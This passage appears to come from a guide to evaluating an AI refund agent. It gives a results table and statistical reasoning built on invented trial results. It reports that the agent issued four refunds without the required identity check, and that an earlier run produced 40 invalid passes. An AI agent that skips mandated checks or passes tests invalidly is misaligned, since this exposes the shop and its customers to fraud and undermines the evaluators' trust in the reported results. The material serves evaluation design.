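| Check of the steps | code looks for a successful identity check before each refund | yes |
| Judge | version, prompt and agreement with staff; grades tone only, with no effect on the pass rate | |
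| Pass rate | 82%; 95 percent interval for similar cases, 76% to 88% | |
| Tasks passed in all five trials | 65% | |
| Wrong results | 90 missing refunds, 56 wrong amounts, 30 refunds that were not due | |
| Forbidden steps | 4 otherwise correct refunds without an identity check | yes |
| Agent that does nothing | passes 30% of tasks | yes |
| Review of transcripts | a scanner read all 820 passes; staff read every flagged one and 150 others, and found no invalid passes | yes |
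| Discarded runs | one earlier run, with 40 invalid passes and 100 failures during an outage | |
| Retest after | any change to the model, prompt, scaffold, tools or refund policy | |

Some unmarked lines still take a different form at other levels. For example, a model evaluation also needs a definition of failure, but a failure there would be a wrong answer. Repeated trials are essential for an agent that acts without review, but optional for a model or a prompt if the evaluator cares only about average accuracy.

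The interval for the pass rate depends on how the shop treats its 1,000 trials. Treating them all as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Averaging the five trials of each task first gives 2.1 points with the invented results behind the table. The interval uses 2.8 points, which also allows for a correlation of 0.2 between the averages of the five versions of each case. The staff found no invalid passes in the 150 unflagged transcripts they read, so probably no more than 2 percent of the unflagged passes are invalid.

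For this decision, the four missing identity checks may matter more than the pass rate. If the shop handles 500 requests a week and they resemble the test, the agent will skip the check about twice a week. The shop could have the refund tool reject any request without a completed check, but it would then have to run the trials again because a tool had changed.
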